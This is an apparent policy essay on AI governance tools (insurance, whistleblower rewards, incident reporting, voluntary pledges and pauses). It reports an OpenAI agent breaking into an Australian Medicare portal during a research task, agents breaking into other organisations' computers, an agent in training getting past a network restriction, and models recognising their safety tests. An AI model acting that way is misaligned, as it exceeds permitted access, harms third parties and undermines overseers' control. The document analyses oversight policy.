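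Supporters of this approach think insurers can do such work better than officials. An article from the Cato Institute, based on a 2012 law review paper, argues that government regulators are not generally better informed than insurers and are not paid for performance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money and may lose customers to a competitor that judges it better.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz consider these hopes too optimistic. A company with insurance has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do to improve safety only offsets this effect, so insured companies may be no safer than uninsured ones.

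Insurers' response to climate risk gives some support to this scepticism. *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes their record of promoting adaptation to climate change as mixed. That is despite decades of claims from storms and floods, and insurers have far fewer claims from AI accidents. An insurer that funded expensive AI safety research would also struggle to stop competitors from copying the policy conditions based on it.

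#### What the market offers

Many insurers have responded to uncertainty about AI by limiting their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including those that protect company directors. A business that loses its cover may use AI more cautiously, but an exclusion contains no guidance on how to make the AI safer.

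Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies against losses from AI that does not work as it should. Insurers at the Lloyd's market in London back these policies. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and tests of AI agents. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI or build applications with it, whose likely losses are easier to estimate than a frontier developer's.

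Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the losses from a $10 billion accident. An insurer that can lose at most $300 million doesn't gain by making a $100 billion accident less severe, so the cap weakens its incentive to reduce harm, just as limited assets weaken a developer's.

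A government could make insurance compulsory, as the United States has done for nuclear power. Each American nuclear site must carry about $500 million of private cover, and reactor owners share further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability to that amount. Legislators therefore had to decide how much of the risk the industry should bear and how much the public should.

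An AI scheme would need more technical judgement. Weil wants insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave in February 2026. Someone would have to measure those capabilities before officials could say how much cover a developer had to buy.

### Employees who report their employers

Whistleblowers give governments a cheap way to learn what happens inside companies, because employees already know what an inspector might spend months trying to discover. An employee who saw a manager hide a bad test result can tell an official which file to ask for. Companies know this and sometimes make speaking out costly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

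The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for such information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's programme began in 2011 and had paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024. The money comes from the penalties, so the payments themselves cost taxpayers little.

The SEC still needs staff to sort good tips from bad ones. It received almost 25,000 in the year to September 2024, of which two people sent more than 14,000. Spending an hour on a first reading of each of the other 11,000 or so would occupy about six employees for the year. The SEC made 47 awards that year, mostly for older tips. An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips, but its staff would need to understand technical claims, for example that a model had learned to recognise its safety tests.

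A good tip also helps only if the agency acts on it. From 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, after investors had lost billions. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated them competently.

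The main AI laws protect whistleblowers but do not pay them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

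Adding rewards would work better in Europe than in California. The SEC rewards whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million. California's penalty for a single violation can't exceed that, so on the SEC's terms a whistleblower would get nothing. Even without the threshold, the full 30% would be at most $300,000. Many AI specialists earn that in a year, so it may not be enough for someone risking a career. In Europe, a €450 million fine would earn a whistleblower at least €45 million. Such large rewards would attract false claims as well as true ones, and the AI Office would need enough staff to tell them apart.

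### The Medicare portal

Incident reporting gets information from companies instead of individual employees. Australia did not require AI companies to report incidents in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts that the government later released.

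| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into the portal and obtained non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff saw the email | 84 |
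| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news had reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. A reporting duty could have reduced the delays but not eliminated them. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California does for critical safety incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

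A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because companies can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI found it only while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The government had not noticed either, and Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). For companies to find such incidents sooner, a law would have to require them to monitor their agents while the agents run, and officials would then have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

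The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. An official AI incident desk with a published address and someone on duty could have saved several of those days. Setting one up takes no AI expertise, although deciding which reports are urgent does.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require incident reports and create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notifying anyone was currently voluntary. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes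 that the review creates no duty.

Companies have to believe that reporting an incident is safer than hiding it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA have long been able to avoid a penalty from the FAA. But the protection has to be limited, or a careless developer could use a quick report to excuse any accident.

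The Australian review also proposes that officials consider a crime of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. A company would commit it by not taking reasonable steps, so prosecutors would have to show which steps were reasonable. The police told Parliament that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia may also struggle to staff the new system. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the plan accounts for the people who would test models and investigate incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A parliamentary inquiry wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*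 (2026). These experts might have noticed the breach before August, but they would come from the same small pool of specialists.

### Promises and pauses

Voluntary commitments require the least from government, because a company sets its own rules and nobody has to pass a law. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or employees, and may face legal trouble if the promise misled people. It can usually avoid these consequences by changing the promise before breaking it.

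Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to stop developing more powerful models if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version dropped this pledge in February 2026, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can reasonably fear that if it stops alone, it may lose its position to a less careful one. But the public would most want the pledge to hold during a race between developers.

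Making a company's plan enforceable only partly solves this problem. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans, but lets them change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Officials can therefore punish a company for violating its current plan, but not for weakening that plan through this process.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He has since appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". If a company ignored the accord, Clayton could criticise the company publicly but would need a separate law to punish it.

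The voluntary commitments on safety and security that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 give some idea of what to expect from later ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting models from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so some may have done more than the researchers could see, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from companies that had done nothing.

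The best evidence for voluntary restraint is that several companies did pause work in 2026 without an order from any government:

- OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
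- Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.
- In September OpenAI paused most remaining work with its most capable models that involved the use of tools, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions delayed the companies in a competitive market, and they came much faster than a regulator's order would have. The European Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X. Anthropic also paused months after dropping its pledge, which suggests that a formal commitment isn't always necessary. These cases are evidence against the view that AI companies will never slow down voluntarily.

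However, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused, their agents had already broken into other organisations' computers and politicians were demanding action, so their restraint may have depended partly on the threat of regulation. The companies also chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's first set of new safeguards did not prevent an agent in training from getting past a network restriction and contacting an outside chatbot on 20 September, 23 days after the company lifted its hold on the large run.

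A longer pause would probably need government help. Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, so they might need an exemption. Officials would also have to check that nobody was cheating. They could use electricity and chip records to see whether a large training run had stopped, but they would have to evaluate the model and its safeguards to decide whether it was safe to start again.
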